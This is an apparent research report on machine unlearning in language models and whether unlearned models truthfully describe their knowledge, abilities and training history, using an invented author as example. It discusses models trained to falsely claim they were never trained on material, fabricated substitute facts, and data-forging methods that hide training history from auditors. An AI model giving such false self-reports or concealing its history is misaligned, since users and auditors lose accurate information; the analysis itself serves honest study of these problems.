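# Whether machine unlearning distorts what a model says about its own history and capabilities

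## What unlearning does to a model, and what a model can say about itself

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that chosen data, facts or skills no longer influence it, without retraining it from scratch. This report concerns large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and answer questions by making such predictions one after another. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Unlearning adjusts these weights again, because the model has no separate file on a particular person that an engineer could delete.

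People also ask a model whether it knows a certain writer, whether it can do a certain task, or what it was trained on. Unlearning bears on all of these answers, because it changes what the model knows and can do and becomes part of its history. Most unlearning research has concentrated on whether the deletion worked, which is a separate question from whether the model's answers about itself stay true.

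### Why developers remove data, and how they write the task down

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that language models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training text, including social security numbers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent, and California has a comparable law. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider a private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. Demand also comes from copyright holders. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles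 in training. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning for another purpose, to reduce malicious use of models, and supplied test questions on hazardous subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The clean way to meet any of these demands is to take the material out of the training data and train again. For a large model that costs far too much to do on request. Developers instead divide the data in two. The forget set, $D_f$, holds the material to remove; the retain set, $D_r$, holds material whose effect should stay. They then search for weights $\theta$ that make the following sum as small as possible, here in the notation of Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*:

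$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer handles the forget set as it used to. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still does well on everything else, and the weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two losses. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss on retained text or a measure of how far the changed model's predictions on that text have moved from the original model's (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence). The weight needs tuning. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 5 in one set of experiments, forgetting improved up to a weight of about 2 and then got worse.

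The forget set is a list of texts, but the request behind it often concerns a whole person or subject. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workaround, in which the developer collects or generates sample texts about the person and unlearns those, hoping the model will forget the rest too. More important for self-description, the summed loss has no term for what the model should say about itself after unlearning. A developer can write such statements into the forget loss, and one family of methods does so. In the other families, what the model says about itself is a by-product of the training.

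### An invented author, and three kinds of self-report

Real people make awkward test cases because nobody knows exactly how much of the training data mentions them. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with twenty questions and answers on topics such as birthplace, genre, awards and the parents' professions. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on all the profiles. Its score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98, which showed that it had learned them. They then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes this setup as the field's de facto testbed.

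Oriane Keltvedt, an author of the same sort, is the running example here. She was born in Tromsø in 1961 and writes historical crime novels, and her father piloted a ferry. A developer trains a model on twenty questions and answers about her, receives a request to delete the information about her, and applies one of the methods described below. A user then asks the model where she was born. Keltvedt and the answers about her are made up, modeled on outputs that researchers have published.

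A self-report is a statement a model makes about its own knowledge, abilities or history. These three kinds of statement are true under quite different conditions.

"I don't know her birthplace" is a report about knowledge. It is true if the model has no usable record that Keltvedt was born in Tromsø. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge from the weights or to suppress it, so that it remains but does not show. The sentence is true after removal but false after suppression, in the sense that matters to Keltvedt, even if the model never again answers a direct question with "Tromsø". The sentence looks the same in both cases. Maini and colleagues raise this difficulty for evaluation generally, since a model that declines every question about a person may still hold information that someone could extract. Most of the direct tests of self-report after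 unlearning concern statements of this kind.

"I cannot do this task" is a report about ability. The task might be to summarise Keltvedt's career or, in the dangerous-knowledge case, to help someone plan an experiment with a pathogen. The sentence is true if the model still fails when a competent person tries seriously to get it to succeed, using reworded requests, worked examples and repeated attempts. A model that has only learned to decline still has the ability, so "will not" would be the accurate wording. Ability also depends on reasoning, since a model might lose a few facts about a procedure and still work it out, or keep the facts and fail to put them together. Li and colleagues' questions are multiple-choice, so a lower score on them is evidence of lost knowledge, from which a loss of ability would still have to be inferred. Researchers have tested models' own statements about lost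 abilities much less than their statements about lost knowledge.

The truth of "I was never trained on texts about her" depends on past events, not on the present state of the weights. The developer did train the model on texts about Keltvedt, so the statement is false, and no unlearning method can make it true. A model retrained from the start without those texts could say the same words truthfully. An accurate report would be closer to "my training included texts about her, and someone later removed their effect". It is hard to see how the model could know this unless the developer put it into the training text or the model's instructions. None of the standard forget losses includes such a text. Tests of this third kind of statement are also scarce.

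### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Ordinary training shows the model a piece of text and shifts the weights so that the text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set. The developer feeds in the question about Keltvedt's birthplace with the answer "Tromsø", works out which change in the weights would make that answer more likely, makes the opposite change, and repeats. Written as a quantity to minimise, with $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, the loss is

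$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

This quantity has no lower bound, so even when "Tromsø" is already very improbable, making it less probable lowers the loss further. Zhang and colleagues show on a simple classifier that the weight updates do not shrink as forgetting proceeds, so the model moves away from its starting point at a steady rate. They call the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish. Very little data can be enough to cause this. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025), gradient ascent on twenty samples about a single invented author cut accuracy on general knowledge by 0.61, to 0.22.

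Maini and colleagues print a sample from a variant that adds a KL retain term. When they asked about an author's literary future, the model's reply began "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". The reply about Keltvedt would be something like "Oriane Keltvedt born born in the the born". Such a reply is hardly a self-report, since it contains no claim, but the user can at least tell that something has gone wrong.

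Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It borrows from a training method that shows the model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and it keeps only the rejected half. With $\pi_{ref}$ for the original model and $\beta$ for a positive constant, the loss is

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

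The added 1 gives the loss a floor. When the changed model finds "Tromsø" far less likely than the original model did, the ratio is close to zero, the loss is too, and there is little left to gain. Put in terms of the weights, each example's push is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a factor

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the two models agree and $W$ is 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. If $\beta$ is 1 and the probability of "Tromsø" has fallen to a hundredth of its old value, $W$ is about 0.02 and training barely lowers the probability further. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic model, drift grows with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO but in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent.

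NPO penalises the right answer without supplying another. Zhang and colleagues found that when NPO is combined with a retain loss, the model writes fluent sentences that follow the template of the correct answer but contain the wrong names. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the templates while the NPO term removes the particular facts. So the user who asks about Keltvedt reads, "Oriane Keltvedt was born in Bergen, Norway." This is a fabrication, a false answer given as fact in place of the removed one. It doesn't mention the model, but stating it flatly implies that the model knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues regard such answers as a good result, because their aim is to imitate a model that never saw the data. A user who wants to know what the model knows is probably worse off than with the gibberish, because nothing in the sentence shows that it is false.

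### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the probability of particular words. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which comes from Li and colleagues, acts inside the model. As a text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. Ren and colleagues give the loss as

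$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f\in D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r\in D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{ref}(x_r)\right\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer of the changed model, and $h_{ref}$ is the hidden state at the same layer of the original. The developer picks a random direction $u$, scales it to length $c$, and keeps it fixed. The first term pulls the hidden state for every forget text towards the same point. The second term, the retain loss, has weight $\alpha$ and keeps the hidden states for all other text where they were. After training, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal whether the question is about Keltvedt's birthplace, her father or her novels.

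Chen and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from Yi-34B, an open model. The model then answered a question about a biological attack with broken fragments that ended in the word "Answer" over and over, but it still gave a correct and orderly reply to a question about clustering algorithms. They also scored 3,000 replies to each kind of question for how predictable the wording was. The scores clearly shifted for hazardous questions but were indistinguishable from the original model's for general ones. If RMU were used to remove Keltvedt, we should expect questions about her to produce something like "The in; Keltvedt, on born answer Answer Answer", and questions about any other novelist to produce a good paragraph. Here too, the output contains no self-report. But the damage stays near the removed subject, so a user who never mentions her probably wouldn't notice it from reading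 the replies.

The choice of target affects how this failure looks. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods of this type for disturbing hidden states without regard to which features carry the knowledge, and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that nobody can tell from the new weights what changed. Some later methods drop the random target. Ren and colleagues describe one that steers the model's internal activity on forget texts towards the region where it already refuses. Its designers located that region using harmful requests and nonsense questions, such as one asking for the capital of a string of symbols. A model changed in this way should decline the question about Keltvedt, which the RMU model answers with gibberish. It would say "I don't know" because a developer chose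 that target, and nothing in the loss would measure whether the birthplace had been removed.

### Training the model to answer "I don't know"

A more direct route to a refusal is to train on one. Maini and colleagues keep each question in the forget set, replace its answer with a statement of ignorance, and train on the result in the ordinary way together with retained data:

$$L_{idk} = L(D_r) + L(D_f^{idk})$$

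$L$ is the normal training loss and $D_f^{idk}$ is the forget set with the new answers. The procedure minimizes the loss rather than maximizing it, so it is generally more stable than gradient ascent. Ren and colleagues class it as suppression because it teaches the model a reply to certain questions and its loss has no term that targets the stored fact.

The new answers come from a list of a hundred, which Maini and colleagues print in full. Read as self-reports, the entries differ a good deal, though they were presumably meant as harmless variations on one message. "I'm not sure" and "I have no knowledge on that subject" are about knowledge, while "My capabilities do not extend to that subject" is about ability. Four entries explicitly mention training, including "I haven't been trained on that topic" and "That hasn't been included in my training data". These claims about training are false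 for the invented authors, because the model learned their profiles in training and the unlearning step is itself further training on questions about them.

A model that has gone through this might answer the question about Keltvedt with "I'm afraid my training didn't cover that." This is a false report about its history, which the model gives because the developer rewarded sentences of that sort whether or not they were true. Of the four families, this is the only one whose loss includes self-reports, so a developer could also write better ones. "I can't give you information about her" would be safer than any claim about training, provided users don't take "can't" as a statement about ability.

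Zhang and colleagues observed that models trained this way also tend to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. Here the model's self-report is wrong in the opposite direction, because it denies knowledge that the model has and that the training was not meant to remove.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, try to get more convincing refusals. They use knowledge editing, a set of techniques for replacing one stored fact with another, and make a refusal the replacement. Because stock phrases gave poor results, they have the model draft a refusal for each question beforehand, one that mentions the subject and avoids misleading details. Twenty people then rated the answers for trustworthiness. An editing method called WISE scored highest, and it kept that rank with the tailored refusals, although its score was slightly lower than with the stock ones. The ratings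 measure how trustworthy the answers seem to readers, so a well-phrased refusal can score high even if the fact is still in the model's weights.

### Replacing facts with invented ones

The substitute answer need not be a refusal. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early and much-cited attempt to remove a subject from a language model, trained the model on false but sensible text. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the procedure, a language model and carefully designed prompts generate the alternative text, and ordinary fine-tuning then makes it the likely continuation. The forget loss can take the same form as for refusals,

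$$L_{FG} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}|x)\right]$$

and only the content of the substitute $\tilde{y}$ differs. Before the change, the model described Harry Potter as the protagonist of J. K. Rowling's novels. Afterwards it described him as "a British actor, writer, and director", and gave his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon.

Asked about Keltvedt, the model might answer, "Oriane Keltvedt was born in Porto, where her parents kept a bakery." This resembles the fabrication that NPO leaves, but it has a different origin. Under NPO, nobody chooses the wrong city; the model gives whatever remains likely after training has made the right one unlikely. Here the training text contains the wrong city, and the model learns it as it would learn any fact. If the user then asks whether the model knows where Keltvedt was born, "yes" may even be a fair description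 of its state, except that what it has learned is false. Ren and colleagues remark that such answers look like those of a model unfamiliar with the material, and so help to hide that any unlearning took place. An outsider therefore has less chance of guessing the model's history from its replies with this family of methods than with any other.

The procedure probably doesn't remove the old facts either. Maini and colleagues cite later work which found that information about Harry Potter was still present afterward, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a follow-up check, concludes in its subtitle that removal is "harder than reported". A model treated this way may therefore hold both Tromsø and Porto, and a user who gets "Porto" has no sign that the other answer is there.

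## What a true statement would be after removal

Whether "Porto" or "I don't know" counts as a good answer from an unlearned model depends on the developer's goal. The usual target is a model that never saw the forget set. *Nullify* (2026), a paper on unlearning methods, still describes retraining without that data as the gold standard. This target is a fairly good guide, with some exceptions, to what a model should say about its knowledge, but a poor guide to what it should say about its past.

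### Three models and the statements that are true of them

This section compares three models. A is the original, whose training data included the twenty questions and answers about Keltvedt. B is the retrained model, which the developer trains from the start without them. C is the unlearned model, made by applying unlearning to A. The comparison assumes for now that no other text in the training data mentions Keltvedt. In the table, C has two columns, one for removal and one for suppression.

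| Statement | A (original) | B (retrained) | C (facts removed) | C (facts suppressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know where she was born" | True | False | False | True |
| "I don't know where she was born" | False | True | True | False |
| "I can't summarise her career" | False | True | True | False, if a determined user can draw the facts out |
| "I was never trained on texts about her" | False | True | False | False |
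| "My training included texts about her" | True | False | True | True |
| "Someone removed the effect of those texts" | False | False | True | False |

If the removal worked, C matches B in knowledge and ability but matches A in training data. So if C copies B's answers word for word, it will describe its knowledge correctly and its history incorrectly.

The ability row in the table needs a qualification. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned from mathematical reasoning traces that its developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model might fail on the problems in that dataset but still solve other hard problems better than if it had never trained on the traces. "I can't do these problems" might then be true of the dataset but misleading about the model's mathematical skill. Under the retraining standard, C should have the same mathematical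 ability as B.

### What the retraining standard asks for

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at this standard, and they write it out formally. Training involves random choices, so the same data gives a slightly different model each time. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Exact unlearning means that the distribution of C equals the distribution of B:

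$$\mathcal{L}(C) = \mathcal{L}(B)$$

Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between them. One common version, borrowed from privacy research, requires that for every set $S$ of possible models

$$\Pr[C \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[B \in S] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with B and C exchanged. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that fix how far the two may differ. A reply depends only on the prompt, the weights and some random sampling, so the same bound applies to replies.

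Suppose B, when asked about Keltvedt, says "I was never trained on texts about her" 60 percent of the time. If unlearning is exact, C says this equally often. The statement is true of B but false of C, which was trained on such texts before unlearning. Meeting the retraining standard can therefore conflict with honesty, at least if honesty includes not making false claims about one's own history.

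The same definition also limits what a listener can learn from the sentence. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, C is at most about 1.105 times as likely as B to give any particular reply. A user who starts out thinking B and C equally likely can be at most about 52.5 percent confident of either after one reply, even a true one. With exact unlearning, the user stays at 50 percent. Better unlearning therefore makes the model's own words less informative about whether it took place. These figures describe an ideal, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nearly all methods with proofs of this kind come from older forms of machine learning and do not transfer easily to generative models.

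The conflict arises when B makes confident claims about its training, such as the four in Maini and colleagues' list of stock refusals. If B's developer instead trains it to answer "I can't tell you what was in my training data", a perfectly matched C will give the same answer, which is probably true of C as well. A developer who wants C to match B and C's answers to be true should start by removing the confident claims from B.

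Even on questions of knowledge, C can match B without being honest. Keltvedt's name was not in B's training data, but B might still answer "Bergen" because Bergen is a likely birthplace for a Norwegian novelist. C should then answer "Bergen" about as often. If C always refused, it would fail the standard, although most people would think the refusal more honest. Yoon and colleagues accept that retrained models can make things up, but call this "orthogonal" to unlearning, which is only about the influence of the deleted data. That seems right as a definition, but it means that a good score against a retrained model is not evidence that the unlearned model's self-reports are true.

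### Removing data does not fix what the model can say

So far, the example has assumed that no text outside the forget set mentions Keltvedt. Other texts probably would mention a real author, so B could still answer some questions about her. If a newspaper interview in the retain set gives her birthplace, B can answer "Tromsø", and C should too. "I don't know where she was born" would then be false from either model, even though the developer deleted everything in the forget set.

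Bogen and colleagues treat this as one of several mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do. They argue that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that the model won't output it, and that suppressing an output doesn't guarantee that the underlying information is gone. A model retrained without a certain phone number might still produce it, since it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model retrained without the pictures of Spiderman the developer found may still have learned what he looks like from pictures of people in costume. They also describe a model retrained without a person's records. When a user enters the person's address and demographic details, the model combines these with patterns from similar people and reveals something about the person's health.

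In the health example, the model could truthfully have said "I know nothing about this person" a moment earlier. Its answers depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so a true statement of ignorance may stop being a useful guide to what it can say once the user supplies a few facts.

The developer also has to decide which texts count as being about her, and whether they include reviews of her novels or an article on Tromsø ferries that names her father. Each choice gives a different B. "I was never trained on texts about her" may be true of B only if "about" is read narrowly. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks partly because somebody has to draw these boundaries, often rather arbitrarily, before making the comparison.

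### Why the weights do not settle the history

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that it is in general impossible for an auditor, or the model itself, to work out the true history from the weights, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the procedure takes a batch of examples, computes the change in the weights that each example calls for, and applies the average. Only the average reaches the weights, so another batch with nearly the same average will move the model to nearly the same place. Thudi and colleagues call the swap forging. Write $g(w, x)$ for the weights after one step from $w$ on batch $x$. To hide an example, the model's owner replaces every batch $x$ that contains it with a batch $\tilde{x}$ that does not, such that

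$$\|g(w, x) - g(w, \tilde{x})\| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error a checker will tolerate in a single step. The owner can then present a training log in which the example never appears, and the model has not changed at all. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends lent you identical bricks and one of them wants his back, you could hand over the other friend's spare and leave the castle standing.

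The proof rests on the fact that averages over large batches vary little. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the updates from single examples, then the average over a batch of $b$ examples lies more than $\varepsilon$ from its expected value with probability at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $b = 10{,}000$, that is one percent. Two batches that each lie within $\varepsilon$ of the expected value lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so either can replace the other. The argument assumes that both batches come from the same data distribution. Thudi and colleagues also tried forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They sampled many batches without the image they wanted to hide and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With large batches, this reduced the error to roughly $10^{-6}$.

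They conclude that unlearning is a property of the process that produces the weights, not of the weights themselves. Whether "I was never trained on texts about her" is true also depends on that process. If two different histories can produce the same weights, the sentence can be true under one and false under the other, so nobody can tell whether it is true by inspecting the weights alone.

Later work suggests that forging would be hard to use for fraud. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, recomputed training steps on four small models and measured the error that ordinary hardware noise produces. When an attacker had to replace a whole batch, the forged steps differed from the real ones by at least 10,000 times the largest such error at the usual numerical precisions, and by about a hundred times at a coarser one. When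 the attacker replaced a single example in a batch of a hundred, the difference was sometimes close to the hardware noise, but not consistently through training. The largest of these models had under six million weights, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, analyse how many possible data points could replace a given one. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of suitable replacements shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. With $d = 10$ and $r = 2$, a tolerance ten times stricter cuts the bound by a factor of 10,000. A forger would need very unusual data, which an auditor could in principle notice. *zkUnlearner* (2025) goes further and provides cryptographic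 proofs of unlearning and defences against two published forging attacks.

The point about self-report mostly holds despite these replies. Suliman and colleagues' checker catches the forger by going through the training log, which a model answering a user's question doesn't have. But the point is stronger for some models than for others. A can state Keltvedt's birthplace, and it is hard to imagine a batch of ordinary text that could have produced this ability without mentioning her. A's weights are therefore good evidence about its history. If C has been thoroughly unlearned, it has no such content left, and its weights are much weaker evidence.

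### Erasing content and falsifying the model's account of itself

Removing knowledge is not in itself deceptive. A developer can erase what a model knows about Keltvedt without causing it to say anything false about itself. Removal becomes falsification when it leads the model to make or imply false statements about what it knows, what it can do or what happened to it. A practical test is to ask the unlearned model a plain question about itself and check the answer against the developer's records. This test gives different results for three ways of responding to questions about Keltvedt.

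The simplest response is silence, where the model returns an empty reply or a filter blocks the answer. Silence makes no claim, so it can't be false. A user may still draw a wrong conclusion, for instance that the novelist they asked about doesn't exist, and a user who tries other novelists may guess that someone has singled her out. The user also can't tell from silence whether the information was removed or suppressed.

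A model's statement about a gap in its knowledge can be fully true after erasure, as long as the wording matches what was actually done. If the removal worked, "I have no information about her" is true of C. So is "Material about her was removed from me," which adds the history. Both statements are false if the material was only suppressed.

An invented substitute such as "Porto" is false, and it also falsely implies that the model knows the answer. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) define honest unlearning as requiring the model to admit the gap consistently, and they judge such substitutes more misleading to users than an open statement of uncertainty. We think they are right, especially when the substitute is consistent. B's guesses would presumably vary among Bergen, Oslo and Trondheim, and a user who asked several times might notice, whereas a model trained on "Porto"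 would repeat it. That repetition would also make the model fail a comparison with B, and Yoon and colleagues accordingly class fact replacement as knowledge editing. Their definition of unlearning also excludes refusal training, so it does not by itself distinguish admitting a gap from inventing an answer.

### Can a model be wrong about a past it does not remember?

One could object to faulting C for a false history, since a model has no record of its training. When A says "my training included texts about her", it can at best infer this from knowing about her. Its claims about its past were never memories, so on this view unlearning cannot have damaged them.

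The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A knows about Keltvedt and correctly infers that it was trained on her. B knows nothing about her and correctly infers that it probably wasn't. C also knows nothing about her and draws the same inference as B, but is wrong. Unlearning makes a rule of thumb that used to work fail for exactly the subjects someone deleted. The objection does establish that C isn't lying, if lying means asserting what one believes to be false. If anyone is dishonest, it is a developer who trains C to make this claim while knowing it is false. Experiments on introspection could test whether models have any more direct access to such changes.

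A broader objection is that a model's statements about itself are only text that training made likely. Šekrst (2026) makes this objection precise in *Who Put the I in AI?*, arguing that a self-report is evidence for the state it reports only if it is about the system that produced it and was partly caused by that state. Šekrst looked for the origin of statements about consciousness in two families of open models, using 66 checkpoints from pretraining and about 90,000 generated continuations. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the huge pretraining corpora but common in the small sets of example dialogues that developers used afterwards. When Šekrst left out the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, most of the trained self-description disappeared. On this evidence, a trained denial is no better evidence about whether a model is conscious than a trained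 affirmation.

The study concerns consciousness, and its models had at most 1.4 billion weights, so applying its findings to unlearning is an extrapolation. The parallel with refusal training is close, though. If a developer trained a model to answer "I don't know," that answer is not evidence that the birthplace has been removed from the model.

Still, a model's self-report can be false even if it is poor evidence. A "no nuts" label on a jar of peanut butter is false even though the jar has no beliefs, and someone may act on it. People also ask models about themselves and rely on the replies. Šekrst's causal condition suggests that, for a better self-report, the model's statement about the deletion would have to depend on the deletion having happened.

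### Telling the model what was removed

The obvious way to arrange this is to tell C about the deletion. The developer could add a notice to the system prompt, the text placed before every user's message, or train C on a short record of what was done. C could then give a true account of its history because of a record that would not exist without the deletion.

This notice would serve Keltvedt badly. She asked the developer to delete information about her, but the notice would name her and reveal to anyone who asked that the model had once held such information and that someone had it removed. Bogen and colleagues note a similar difficulty with suppression, since a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman needs some way to recognise Spiderman. A more detailed notice would also give more of the deleted material back to the model. With dangerous knowledge, an attacker could use a precise list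 of removed topics to decide what to try to recover, especially if the method only suppressed the knowledge.

Disclosing the deletion also makes C differ from what the retraining standard requires, since B has no deletion to report. This is less of a problem if the notice appears only in the system prompt. The notice then affects only the product that users see, and an auditor can compare C's weights with B's.

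A less specific notice avoids most of these problems. The developer could tell the model that some material has been removed from it, without saying what, and have it answer the question about Keltvedt with "I have no information about her. Some material has been removed from me, and I can't tell whether that included her." This answer is true of C if the removal worked. But the model has to give this answer for every unfamiliar name. If it mentioned deletion only for people who had requested it, a user could identify them by trying a list of names.

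How much detail a model gives should probably depend on why the developer removed the material. If the developer has publicly announced that it removed hazardous biology, or removed a newspaper's articles after a public lawsuit, the model reveals little by saying so in general terms. For private individuals, the general notice seems to be the most a model should give, and the developer and its auditors should keep the detailed record. Ren and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a detailed summary of their training data. Providers could publish a general account of removals alongside it.

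There is little direct evidence on whether a model would use such a notice properly. Bogen and colleagues describe system prompts as generally imprecise when developers use them to suppress content. Gu and colleagues found that models changed by gradient ascent or by scrambling hidden states rarely admitted ignorance, even after a strong reminder in the prompt. This is only weak evidence against disclosure, because reminding a model is different from informing it of a particular event in its past. But a model that answers in gibberish whenever Keltvedt comes up is unlikely to report the notice correctly, so the choice of unlearning method may limit what disclosure can achieve.

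## Tests of what unlearned models say about their knowledge

Most unlearning studies check whether a model still gives the removed answer and pay less attention to what it says instead. Gu and colleagues focused on what it says instead, and their study is the most direct test of self-report after unlearning so far. They compared nine methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and took their test questions from the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. They repeated some of the tests on a second model with about eight billion weights, which they call Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another.

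### What honesty requires of a model with a gap

The definition starts from earlier work that divides honesty in language models into self-knowledge and self-expression. A model has self-knowledge if it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Its self-expression is good if it states this faithfully and consistently.

This sets two requirements for unlearning. The model should remain as useful and honest as before on retained material. It should also lose the removed knowledge, admit this, and keep admitting it when the user rewords or repeats the question.

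Gu and colleagues count three kinds of reply about removed material as dishonest. The model may confidently reconstruct what it was supposed to forget, make up an explanation or substitute fact, or express uncertainty but abandon it when the question is reworded or mildly followed up. Their example of fabrication is Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of severe cardiovascular risks. After unlearning with RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states, the model gave a made-up description of the drug. After NPO, the method that lowers the probability of the right answer, it repeated abnormal strings of tokens. The made-up description is more dangerous because a patient might believe it.

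Consistency should not be required for every request, because a model that writes two different poems when asked is not being dishonest. The definition requires it only for factual or high-risk questions, where two versions of a question should bring out the same state of knowledge. That seems reasonable, because the weights don't change between a user's messages. A model that disclaims a fact and then claims to know it has therefore misdescribed itself at least once.

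### How the measures work

The basic measure is the refusal rate $R$, the share of questions about removed knowledge on which the model declines to answer or says it is uncertain. Gu and colleagues asked each model roughly 1,200 free-form questions, with and without a reminder to refuse when unsure. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and single words such as "sorry" or "unclear". To check the program, they had GPT-4.1-mini judge 4,000 replies. The judge agreed with 87.6 percent of the program's refusal labels, and the program wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the replies that were not refusals.

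The next measure, $S$, is the stability of those refusals. Whenever the model refuses, the tester asks, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and demands a yes or a no. A "Yes" or another refusal counts as standing by the first answer. The product of the two measures gives the share of all questions on which the model refuses and then stands by it:

$$R_2 = R \times S, \qquad S = \frac{\text{questions refused in both rounds}}{\text{questions refused in the first round}}$$

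A model that refuses 60.86 percent of questions and stands by 74.66 percent of its refusals would refuse about 609 of 1,000 questions the first time. It would drop about 155 of those refusals and stand by the other 454 or so, which gives an $R_2$ of about 45 percent.

The follow-up is one of the few questions in this field about a model's own knowledge, but a model with a habit of saying "yes" would do well on it without any self-knowledge. Another of the study's measures gives some idea of this habit by recording how often a model says "Yes" when asked if its own earlier answer to a commonsense question was reasonable, whether or not that answer was correct. The RMU model said "Yes" about 90 percent of the time, yet it stood by only about 14 percent of its few refusals. So the habit can't explain all of the stability scores, though it may raise some of them.

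### The RMU model answers as readily as before

These are the main results for Zephyr-7B. BLUR and ME+GD, like RMU, scramble or flatten what the model computes for the removed material. "IDK" means further training on refusals, and ReVa is the study's own method, explained later in this section. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Refused the first question (%) | Refused and stood by it (%) | Refusals that held (%) |
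|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85 | 1.53 | 83 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 | 14 |
| BLUR | 8.76 | 6.64 | 76 |
| ME+GD | 3.58 | 3.10 | 87 |
| RMU + IDK | 63.41 | 26.17 | 41 |
| RMU + ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 | 75 |
| BLUR + ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 | 98 |

The original model and the RMU model hardly ever refused. Their refusal rates, 1.85 and 1.36 percent, differ by about six questions in 1,200, which is well within the error of a program that wrongly flags 2.3 percent of ordinary replies as refusals. So RMU had no visible effect on how often the model admitted ignorance.

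On the multiple-choice version of the questions, where guessing among four options earns 25 percent, the original model scored 64.7 percent and the RMU model with ReVa added scored 30.6 percent. By this measure, the unlearned model had lost most of the knowledge behind the original's answers. Both models still answered nearly every question, so a user who sees only a reply has little to warn them of the difference.

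If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, a score of 64.7 percent means that it knows about 53 percent of the answers, and a score of 30.6 percent means that it knows about 7 percent. An honest model, refusing exactly when it didn't know, would therefore refuse about 47 percent of the questions before unlearning and 93 percent afterwards. These are rough estimates, since recognising an answer on a list is easier than producing it. But they suggest that the original model was already claiming far more knowledge than it had, and that unlearning removed much of the knowledge that had partly justified its confidence.

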